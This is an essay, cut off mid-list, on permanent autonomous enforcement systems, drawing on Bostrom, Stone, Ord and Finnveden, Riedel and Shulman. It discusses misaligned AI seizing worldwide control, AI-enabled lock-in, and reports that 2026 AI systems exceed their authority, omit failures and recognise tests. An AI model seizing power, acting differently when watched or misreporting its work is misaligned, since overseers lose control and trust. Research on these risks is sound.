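# Permanent autonomous enforcement: why a system able to police everyone invites concentrated power and war

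## What a permanent enforcement system is, and the argument against it in outline

A permanent autonomous enforcer is a proposed machine-run system that would detect certain forbidden acts anywhere in a civilisation and stop them by force, with powers that have no expiry date. "Autonomous" means that it could detect, decide and act without needing people to carry out its orders. The rules it enforces are its code, which is usually short: no weapons that could end civilisation, no wars of conquest, and no AI strong enough to overpower the enforcer. Nobody has built such a system. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) imagined a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks) that the people living under it would hardly notice from day to day, because it would act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". Fuller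 proposals appeared in 2025 and 2026, along with recurring worries that whoever controlled the enforcer would control everyone, and that rivals might go to war before letting anybody finish it.

One version, meant for Earth, builds on *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. David Matolcsi's *Pause at least after unipolarity* (2026) argues that such a deal becomes really stable only when neither side can leave it. The great powers would have to give AI systems so much military strength that people could no longer fight them off. Those systems would then use force against anyone who built a superintelligence or other terrible weapons, and against any major power that invaded another. Neither government could switch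 off the surveillance on its own territory, even if it changed its mind.

The other version would operate in space. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent enforcer. The enforcer would stay stronger than anyone in the colony the probe founds and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It would have to be there already because news that someone had conquered a galaxy might take millions of years to reach the neighbours.

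### Four properties

A permanent enforcement system reaches everyone, uses force that nobody can resist, acts without needing people to carry out its decisions, and has no planned end. Many familiar institutions have one or two of these properties. Removing the properties one at a time helps show what each contributes.

Without universal reach, an enforcement system is something like a surveillance state. Such a state may know nearly everything its subjects do, but its power stops at the border. Bostrom lists what can happen to a badly run country in a world of many countries: competitors overtake it, other states invade or intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign science filters in, and happier societies nearby give reformers an example to cite. A single world order has no outside countries to exert these pressures. Bostrom also notes that even a world government would not be supreme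 in his sense if independent space colonies lay within range of Earth, so an enforcer that polices only one planet stops being universal once a colony escapes it.

An enforcement system without irresistible force can only raise an alarm. Jordan Stone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, reports a suggestion of this kind from Jacob Watts: a distributed machine system that watches for experiments able to wreck the universe, instantly deletes everything else it sees, and alerts others without being very powerful itself. Treaties that rely on inspection are also alarms in this sense. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, centred on verification because the parties don't trust each other. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an article about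 the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes a similar agreement with joint control over the supply of new chips, shared knowledge of where all existing chips are, and data centres that each side can audit. Inspection can expose cheating, but governments still decide how to respond, and they still have armies. Matolcsi points out that in *AI 2040* the parties keep missiles aimed at one another until very late in the story.

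A world government run by people could have the reach to police everyone and, if it had disarmed everybody else, the force. But it would not be independent of its own staff, because soldiers can refuse to shoot and generals can change sides. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) divide the overthrow of states from within into coups that the army or security forces launched or chose not to stop, and rebellions that succeeded even though the state's supporters opposed them throughout. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. If AGI systems loyal to the regime's goals filled every critical post, coups by essential supporters would no longer be a danger. If the regime were also powerful enough relative to the population, rebellions could not succeed.

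An autonomous enforcer doesn't need people to carry out its work, but a person may still control it. A robot army that obeys one president's every order is autonomous in this sense, since the president needs nobody else's cooperation to use it.

The absence of a planned end is the least clear-cut of the four. An enforcer with a fixed end date would be more like emergency powers for a dangerous few decades. Eric Neyman (2025) proposes roughly this in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). His peace-keeping AI is a transitional arrangement that a consensus of the world's major powers could amend or retire. Matolcsi likewise suggests that the treaty forces might stand down if all the major powers agreed. But any one power could block an exit that requires unanimous consent, so such a system might end or might run forever. Forethought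 also raises the possibility of switching the system off, ideally once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. That is billions of years away, so the system would be permanent for practical purposes.

An AI that seized power for goals of its own would also have all four properties, so they don't distinguish it from an enforcer. The difference is that people choose an enforcer's code, whereas nobody approved the goals of an AI that took over. Matolcsi treats a misaligned AI (one whose goals are not those its makers intended), a victorious country and a peacefully assembled coalition as three candidates for the same position of worldwide military control. The enforcer's builders are therefore relying on having given it the goals they intended.

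### The vocabulary of dominance

Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The concept is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine or a universal, self-enforcing moral code would all qualify. A singleton does not have to run daily life, since it can contain any number of independent agents who disagree about nearly everything.

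An enforcer clearly has the first of Bostrom's abilities. Whether it has the second, control over the major features of a domain, depends on the code. Forethought's version might collect taxes and would restrict who may send probes where, which sounds like that kind of control. A treaty enforcer that only stopped invasions and superintelligence projects is a more marginal case, though Bostrom's picture of a nearly invisible machine suggests he would count it.

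An actor has a *monopoly of force* when no other actor, or group of actors, could resist it by arms. This is narrower than world government, because the holder might leave countries alone on everything except weapons, which is what Matolcsi hopes for. It also requires much more than being the leading military power. A commenter on his essay suggested that the United States already had a monopoly of force around 2000. Matolcsi disagreed, because China had nuclear weapons then and an American attack might have brought in Russia, with its far larger arsenal.

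A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder gain a monopoly of force. A government with such a lead might decide not to use it, and in principle could hold off until a competitor caught up. But Forethought requires the enforcer to maintain this advantage over its colony at all times, which might mean watching industrial growth and checking every new superintelligence that the colonists build.

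*Lock-in* is the hardest of these terms to define. Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards, with "a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities". They also considered an older definition, from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, in which key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change. But that definition leaves open who would find change impossible. A machine built to dislike certain changes might be able to make them and still never do so.

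The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows, but writes that lock-in in this sense is "basically just a large amount of predictable path-dependence". Path-dependence means that outcomes depend on how earlier events happened to go. There is no sharp line between ordinary path-dependence and lock-in, because the definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

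Doing without an enforcer can also lock in an outcome. Finnveden and colleagues' examples of lock-in include human extinction and a rush of independent colonists in different directions that puts global coordination permanently out of reach. Any claim of lock-in also has to specify *which* feature gets locked in. Forethought explicitly calls its proposal a lock-in event. Neyman hopes that a peace-keeper with a narrow enough job would lock in almost nothing, though he grants that a carelessly drafted code could lock in more. For example, a code that named the United States and China might keep both important long after few people lived there. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the prohibitions and the machine enforcing them could be nearly fixed while religion, culture and forms of government stayed about as open as before.

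### The argument

The case against building an enforcer draws together worries that these writers mostly raise separately. Laid out as premises, it goes like this.

1. To work, an enforcer must be unbeatable. If the American or Chinese army could defeat the treaty forces, the treaty would bind each country only for as long as that country felt like complying. In space the demand is stricter still. Forethought wants an "unchallengeable" system in every inhabited star system, with complete reliability, because a single colony that slips through might destroy everything its actions can reach.

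2. Control of an unbeatable enforcer is therefore control of everyone. Control could mean writing the code, amending it later, giving the machines orders, or having hidden a back door in them during construction. A short code limits what the enforcer is *for*, but the same sensors and weapons would serve a longer code just as well.

3. Permanence raises the value of that control and the cost of a mistake. Winning an election buys a few years of power, and the losers can try again. Here the prize might last as long as civilisation does, and so might an error in the code. Bostrom's phrase for the danger is that all the eggs are in one basket.

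4. Rivals will therefore distrust any builder, and they cannot easily agree on joint control. Each side would want proof that the other had not rigged the system. They would also face a *commitment problem*, a situation in which a deal would suit both sides but one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. *freeing thucydides* (2026), an essay on how AI might end great-power rivalry, gives the standard case: once a country has disarmed, its neighbours can break their promises at will. A working enforcer would fix this, but the parties have to get through the building of it first.

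5. A rival who expects to lose for good has a reason to attack first. Political scientists call this *preventive war*, war begun now because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. Neyman fears something close to it in any race to superintelligence, where a government that is behind might start even a nuclear war to keep an enemy from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader of *freeing thucydides* objected in the same spirit that rising stakes might become intolerable to the players before they could strike a bargain.

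The conclusion is that either nobody builds the enforcer, somebody builds it by force, or somebody builds it and people then misuse it.

The premises lead to these outcomes in different ways. Distrust (premise 4) can make the negotiations fail, leaving no enforcer. Or one side may go ahead anyway, which can lead to the attack in premise 5. If the war cripples everybody's AI industry, there is still no enforcer, and far more harm has been done. If one side wins outright, it can impose an enforcer on the rest. Misuse comes from premises 2 and 3 and doesn't depend on how the enforcer came to be built. It includes *capture*, in which a person or group takes over the enforcer, openly or secretly, for its own ends, and the simpler case of builders who meant to abuse it from the start. An enforcer imposed by force could also be misused, so the outcomes overlap.

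The claim leaves out the possibility that rivals agree to build an enforcer and that it then keeps faithfully to a decent code. Neyman wants this outcome, and Matolcsi would prefer it if an enforcer has to exist at all. The premises as worded do not rule it out, because rivals who "cannot easily agree" might still agree, and those with a reason to attack might not. The strength of the conclusion depends on how strong each premise is once someone fills in the details, and it could differ between Earth and space. Colonists who grow up under a probe's enforcer never get a chance to strike first, because it was there before them. In that case the dangerous period is before launch, while the powers at home are still arguing over what the probe will carry.

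## Why anyone would want one

The case for an enforcer begins with an old argument for having governments at all. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes asked how people would live if nobody had the power to make them keep the peace. He thought they would be roughly equal in their ability to kill one another, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Strength would therefore keep nobody safe. People would fight over goods and reputation, but also out of fear, which Hobbes called "diffidence". A man who is content with what he has can't be sure that his neighbours are content too, so it is prudent to overpower them before they overpower him, and they can reason the same way about him.

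Promises would not solve this, because whoever kept a promise first would be at the mercy of anyone who didn't. As Hobbes put it, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His remedy was a common power, one man or one assembly that everybody authorises to act for them all, with enough force to make breaking the peace more dangerous than keeping it. People can then keep their word without worrying that they will be the only ones who do. This argument holds even if everyone has decent motives, as long as they are afraid of each other.

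Hobbes saw that kings faced one another as lawless individuals do, with forts and guns on their borders and spies in each other's countries, yet he did not call for a king over all kings. He thought a state could stay constantly ready for war and still protect its subjects' work, so they would not suffer the misery of individuals living without law. This reason for having no ruler above states gets weaker as the worst-behaved state or person becomes able to do more damage. It has been weaker since nuclear weapons arrived in 1945 than it was when Hobbes published Leviathan in 1651.

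### The urn of inventions

The best-known modern argument of this kind is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn, with no way to put one back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

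His main example is a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could have asked his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would have agreed without knowing the reason, and explaining it would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have made students wonder why it was banned. No government could have rounded up all the glass and metal. Sooner or later people would have started destroying cities, out of hatred, for ransom, or out of curiosity.

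Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The default condition is roughly how the world is now. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake. And motives vary so widely that a few people (Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

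Bostrom calls easy-to-make nuclear weapons a type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it, even if it harms them too, can cause it. In type 2a, only a few powerful actors have the weapons, but each has a strong incentive to use them. He imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so whichever side struck first would survive more or less intact. In type 2b, no single actor can do much harm, but many people each gain a little from doing something that ruins everyone if enough of them do it, as in a much worse version of global warming.

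Type 0 is an accident in which well-meaning and well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology that has a hidden flaw. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute nothing. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

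Stopping all invention to avoid a black ball would itself be a catastrophe, though Bostrom favours slowing the most dangerous technologies relative to the protective ones. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to devastate civilisation, would cut type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would require one such person, or ten, or ten thousand. If each of those is about equally likely, halving the group would prevent devastation only in a narrow range of cases.

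That leaves policing and global governance. For type 1, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who started preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. But if even one state declined to watch its citizens, someone there could start a pandemic that spread to the rest, so somebody has to be able to force every state to take part. Type 2a needs global governance more directly, because the dangerous actors are the states themselves.

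Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait to build a surveillance system until they saw a black ball coming. The superpowers managed only limited disarmament, even though everyone accepted for decades that the threat of nuclear annihilation was real. A surveillance system would take years to build, but governments might have only days or hours of warning if a laboratory published a result and a blogger then worked out how anybody could use it to kill people.

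Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because he takes them to be well known. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable.

Even taken at face value, the hypothesis supports only two features of an enforcer, universal reach and force that no state could resist. But Bostrom's panopticon has human officers, and a vulnerability can close, for instance when somebody invents an affordable protection. The world stays vulnerable for good only if no protection is possible. The arguments for a system that runs without people and has no end date come mostly from thinking about space.

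### When more colonies mean more danger

The usual advice for surviving catastrophes that could wipe out a planet is to live on more than one. That works for asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, and settling enough star systems works for supernovae. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that spreading out increases the danger from events that could start in one place and destroy a civilisation of any size. Stone lists ten candidates, with best guesses at the odds.

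| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
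| Collapse of society, or loss of what makes it valuable | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

The machines would be probes that copy themselves, spread from star to star and attack any sign of technology. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more strange matter on contact. In vacuum decay, space would drop into a lower-energy state, and a bubble of altered physics would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

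Many of these numbers are placeholders. Stone assigned 10% to most of the speculative physics to express ignorance and says a conservative figure would be nearer 1%, but also suspects that the list contains fewer than half of the real dangers. The argument doesn't depend on any single row, because if even one such disaster is possible, each independent colony is another place where somebody might cause it, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the most likely motive for doing so deliberately is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

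Toby Ord, in a comment on Stone's post, wrote that a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. In his simple model, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilisation and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everybody's. As long as one planet survives the century, its people can resettle the others. With *N* planets, the chance that all of them fail separately in the same century is 0.1ᴺ, which shrinks very fast as *N* grows. The chance that at least one of them destroys everything is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ, which grows almost in proportion to *N* at first.

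| Planets | All fail separately | One destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.0004% | 0.0104% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% |
| 100,000 | practically nil | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically nil | 63% | 63% |

The total risk is lowest at six planets. At about 105,000, the civilisation is as much at risk as it was on one. Ord calls the model overly simple and the inputs arbitrary, but the overall pattern is fairly robust. If each planet were a hundred times less likely to destroy the rest, the safest number would rise only from six to eight, although the risk at a million planets would fall from 63% to about 1%. The safest number isn't necessarily the best, since someone who thinks a million flourishing worlds are far better than six might accept a good deal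 of extra risk to have them.

Ord thinks it might not be hard to get the risk down to 1% per century. Keeping it there across 100 billion systems would be much harder, since each system would have to keep its own share to one in ten trillion. He also suspects that the risk depends on the number of independently governed systems rather than the number of people. A well-run system can restrain its most reckless citizen, but star systems with no common authority, like Hobbes's people without a government, can't restrain the most reckless among them.

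Stone concludes that a governance system able to prevent these disasters would have to meet six requirements.

1. It spreads ahead of human civilisation, or at least along with it, through all the space that people can affect.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead down one of those routes.
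5. It has, or can call on, the power to stop anyone from going through with it.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations and either work with them or build itself into them, so that the other conditions go on holding.

Stone says that conditions 3 to 5 "basically describe God" and admits that the idea has "very authoritarian vibes". Stone would ban interstellar travel until somebody has solved the problem, because a colony that leaves earlier may end up beyond anyone's control.

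### Whether anyone could destroy everything

Vacuum decay matters most here because no defence could stop it if it happened. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, pointed out under Stone's post that the 50% in the table is roughly the chance that vacuum decay is possible in principle. Physicists are much more doubtful that anybody could cause it.

The figure drew on a survey that Stone helped to run, reported in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025). Of the 105 researchers approached, 20 replied. Asked how likely it is that the present vacuum is only metastable (stable for now, with a lower-energy state available), seven said 70% to 95%, seven said 10% or less, and six said 50%, often to mean that nobody can know. The average was 45.6%. Asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay in a metastable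 vacuum, 11 said there was no chance and five said 90% or more. This split is more informative than the reported average of 18.8%, which seems inconsistent with the answers, since five replies of at least 90% would alone bring the average of 20 people to at least 22.5%.

The optimists' main argument was that the vacuum has already survived the extreme heat of the early universe and billions of years of cosmic ray collisions. The five at the other end thought that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. This convinced Stone but not Finnveden, who replied that physicists can describe a black hole with a mass of 10<sup>100</sup> kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms.

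Alessandro Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that, if the standard theory of particle physics holds at very high energies, a bubble of vacuum decay would need only about 500 joules to start growing, roughly what an electric kettle uses in a quarter of a second. But about a thousand Higgs bosons would have to overlap in one tiny region, and a collision between a few particles is exponentially unlikely to produce that, however energetic it is. This is why cosmic rays are safe, but it also means their long harmless record is little evidence that a machine designed to produce the right arrangement would be safe. Strumia speculates about future colliders that might do it, and about controlling the bubble to extract energy, which would give people a reason to try.

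The essay *Destroying the universe* works through the engineering and estimates about a 25% chance that a galactic civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. Roughly 10% comes from the Higgs field and 16% from possible instabilities in quantum gravity, though the second figure is admittedly a guess. The Higgs route would start with a particle accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and the later steps might be harder. The essay advises against a laissez-faire approach to colonising space if the vacuum is metastable and somebody could trigger its decay, because a single advanced civilisation could then destroy most of the future's value.

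Stone's claim that catastrophe is practically certain assumes, as Stone says, that the disasters are possible. But colonies are not independent tosses of a coin with known odds. One commenter, MichaelStJules, compared the situation to holding a coin that might have heads on both sides. If there is a 75% chance that nobody can ever trigger vacuum decay, the total risk from it can never exceed 25%, however many colonies there are. Stone replied that a civilisation may have no way to tell a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999% of the time. Both points seem right, and together they make an enforcer look like insurance against a total loss that may well be impossible. In the 2026 follow-up, Stone's own credence that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation ranges from 20% to 70% "depending on the day".

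### Defence, agreement and resilience

Most of the other serious dangers on the list involve one party attacking another, so they depend on whether space is *defence-dominant*, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it. In 2025 Stone thought space was not defence-dominant. Nations take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour, and Stone argued that at the limits of technology some weapon would beat every defence.

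Finnveden thought defence was more likely to win. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny target, using a narrow laser beam or a fast-moving rock. The attacker sees the target only as it was when the light left it, so the defender can make the attack miss by moving the target unpredictably. He called this just one argument and put the chance of offence-dominance somewhere below 50%. He also noted that the self-replicating machines in the scenario Stone quoted kill civilisations that are still primitive. An advanced civilisation could watch for hostile probes and destroy them before they built up enough weaponry.

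Stone has since changed position and now thinks basic physics will probably settle the question in favour of defence. The follow-up suggests that fields of debris around a star system could wreck anything arriving at close to the speed of light. Hostile probes remain a worry if somebody releases them into empty space, where they can multiply undisturbed.

Defence-dominance would remove much of the case for policing conquest, but it would not protect against vacuum decay. It would also create a problem that Aviel Parrack raised in another comment on the 2025 post. If nobody can invade a star system, nobody can rescue the people inside it, even if their rulers torture them for a million years. Preventing this would require something to be in place before the colony could defend itself, which is a reason to want an enforcer even if survival is not at stake.

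Stone's follow-up also names three conditions that together make disaster likely: actors are powerful enough to cause it, their values and decisions diverge, and there are many of them. Removing any one of these reduces the threat. Stone thinks divergence may be the easiest to remove, and calls its absence one of the best reasons to be less alarmed. If there are moral truths that advanced civilisations tend to discover, or if similar AI systems end up running most colonies, they might all decide against experiments that could end the universe.

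It is unclear how much comfort this offers. Even if nearly all of 100 billion systems agreed, there could still be one exception. Agreement also would not prevent an accident of Bostrom's type 0. And civilisations could converge on the wrong morality. If the most likely motive for destroying everything is to end suffering, a shared morality that puts ending suffering first might make the disaster more likely. Stone notes that if every system ran the same program, the chance of catastrophe would be very close to either 0 or 1.

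Resilience is a more practical substitute for policing. A society that can absorb an attack doesn't have to prevent every attempt. On Earth, Bostrom recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks, stronger public health systems and better air filtration, all of which would reduce the harm from a biological weapon, whoever released it. Resilience can also help between states. By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, many of them on submarines, and nuclear strategists widely believe that this made the standoff more stable, even though nobody was policing the superpowers. But that stability depended on technology, such as how hard submarines are to find, and Bostrom notes that advances in sensing and AI are now eroding it.

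Distance is the only protection against vacuum decay. In a model at the end of *Destroying the universe*, colonists spread outward from one galaxy, and some of the galaxies they settle trigger decay. If the colonists travel close enough to the speed of light, those at the frontier stay ahead of the bubbles of decay and survive, though most of what the colonists built is destroyed. If they travel somewhat slower, the bubbles catch nearly everybody.

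### Does prevention need a single enforcer?

If the premises hold and some acts would destroy everything, punishing people afterwards is useless, and the threat of punishment won't stop someone who is willing to die. Somebody has to be able to stop such acts beforehand, wherever they might happen. A single machine need not do this, and who or what should do it depends on the danger.

National police forces could do most of the policing of cheap weapons on Earth, provided that something could compel the states that refused. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. The argument for a single superior force is strongest for a first-strike race between great powers, because any body that keeps the peace has to be able to overrule the most powerful state. Bostrom observes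 that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower would do as well as a world institution, though this would probably worry other states. An enforcer may not help at all with accidents from hidden dangers, because it might well approve an experiment that everyone, even if properly coordinated, would have judged safe.

Distances in space are so great that whatever stops a disaster must already be nearby. Some of Stone's critics readily accept this. A commenter called Buck expected people to send AI monitors along with the settlers and "force them not to do stuff", and Finnveden cited that as an example of the solutions that made him optimistic. So the optimists' answer to the danger is close to an enforcer. Ord suggested settling most worlds in ways that leave their inhabitants unable to threaten anyone, for instance in low-technology utopias or in virtual worlds run by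 machines, but someone would still have to make sure that the inhabitants stayed that way.

All of these need a rule that holds everywhere, though not a single command or design behind it, and Stone considers ways of sharing the job. The rule does not have to cover much, either. If triggering vacuum decay takes an accelerator many times longer than the distance to the Moon, a monitor could look for enormous construction projects and ignore nearly everything else people do. If it needs only a laboratory, the monitor would have to watch every laboratory, and the system would start to resemble the one Stone compared to God.

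Ord's model leaves out another risk, that the enforcer itself ruins everything. Copies of one design could share a flaw, so spreading to more planets would not reduce this risk. Suppose it is one in a thousand per century, and the enforcer otherwise works perfectly. On Ord's numbers, a civilisation of six planets would be foolish to accept the enforcer, because the danger it removes is only six in a million. The two risks are equal at about a thousand planets. At a million planets, the enforcer would replace a 63% risk with one of 0.1%, and refusing it would be very hard to defend.

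## How machines could make enforcement permanent, mistakes included

An enforcer with a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of ruining everything would almost certainly do so within a million years, or 10,000 centuries. A permanent enforcer would have to be far more stable than any institution people have run. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make such stability possible, allowing an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, plausibly trillions. If they are right, the institution could pursue a mistaken goal for just as long.

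### What ended past regimes

Invasion is the most obvious cause of a regime's fall. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without fighting it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but its government decided it needed them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world regime would face no outside threats, unless it encountered aliens.

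Rulers also die, and the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), called succession the key to how long totalitarian states last. He argued that future leaders need some contact with the outside world, or the country falls behind its rivals, but that what they see there may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government. A permanent enforcer would come close to combining both dangers.

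The evidence on succession is mixed. In *When Dictators Die*, the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that a dictator's death in office rarely leads to regime change. Of the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, 87% left regimes that were still intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a news report on their work. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that coups happened in 6% of the years when a dictator died in office and 32% of the years when one left power some other way. This is probably partly because rulers who die in office had a secure enough hold on power to keep it until then.

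But a regime can survive while its aims change. The Communist Party still ruled the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, though the next leaders dropped much of what their predecessors had stood for. Permanent enforcement depends more on the aims lasting than on the regime lasting, so Caplan's point mostly holds despite these numbers. AI systems don't age, and copies kept in many places would survive an accident or an assassination.

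Coups and rebellions have ended many regimes too, but a ruler with enough loyal AI systems would no longer have to fear them. New technology could still bring change, because it can favour different values and institutions. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop causing such changes once people had invented everything they could. Finnveden and colleagues think it would stop mattering earlier for a dominant power with as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, because no invention would favour a powerless group's values strongly enough to let that group overtake it.

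Each of these forces has also ended bad governments. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, anyone who removes death and disobedience to protect a good code would lose one of the main ways people have discovered that a code is bad.

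### Keeping the same goals for a million years

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* has four steps, beginning with how to store goals without loss. Computers hold information as discrete symbols, so a machine can keep several copies, compare them and restore any symbol that differs from the majority. The chance that random damage corrupts most of the copies falls exponentially with the number of copies. Cleverer methods need less duplication. The noisy-channel theorem in information theory implies that, for long enough messages, engineers can make errors as rare as they like while storing only a fixed multiple of the original data.

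Calculations need protection too, because small errors could build up over many steps. A machine can run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass the most common answer to the next step. The amount of duplication needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

All of this assumes errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a computer damages every copy inside it, so the copies also have to be far apart. Copies spread across the Earth would survive anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort to destroy them all. Natural catastrophes on that scale are rare, and asteroids and supervolcanoes would do most of their harm by blocking sunlight, which nuclear-powered machines would not need.

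A written code would still leave gaps. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about a dilemma that modern technology created. But an AI could spend years discussing a code with the people who drafted it, and its successors could consult a stored copy of it about cases the drafters never imagined.

The second step is to delegate every essential job to AI systems that share the institution's goals. Human agents always want other things as well, such as survival, status and sex. Designers might build AI systems that are more single-minded, test them in many simulated crises, and perhaps read their thoughts. Nobody yet knows how to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI reliably adopt the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem is easier for someone who only wants lock-in. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could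 be slow and expensive because a dominant institution can ban better competitors. Its goals would also only have to be roughly right. A system meant to stop weapons of mass destruction could get unusual cases wrong, as long as it stopped every flagrant use and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

The proposed enforcers would have to do without some of these concessions. Forethought wants a superintelligence that can stay ahead of colonists who may be building their own superintelligences. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a peace-keeper that would keep improving itself so that everyone else's AI could safely improve too. Each improvement would put a new system in charge of enforcement, one that its predecessors may not fully understand.

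AI systems in 2026 fall well short of what either version needs. They follow instructions most of the time, but evaluators still catch them exceeding their authority or failing to mention things that went wrong, and the methods for monitoring them have gaps. Some also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. Forethought accepts that perfect reliability isn't possible today. This doesn't refute Finnveden and colleagues, who claim only that enough time and effort could probably solve the problem, but it does mean that nobody can point to a working example.

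The third step deals with *value drift*, a gradual change in what a system is trying to do. Error correction ensures that a machine runs its program correctly, but an enforcer has to learn about the world, and learning could change its goals. People seem to store their values in a mix of habits and intuitions that new experience can shift, and AI may be similar. Goals also refer to concepts, so if an AI's understanding of "war" or "person" changed, its aims might change too, even though its code was unchanged.

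Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks, which an institution could combine.

1. It resets machines that do routine work to an earlier, well-tested state as often as possible.
2. Where a job requires long experience, it has less experienced machines supervise the work. They can't judge every decision, but they can stop a catastrophic one.
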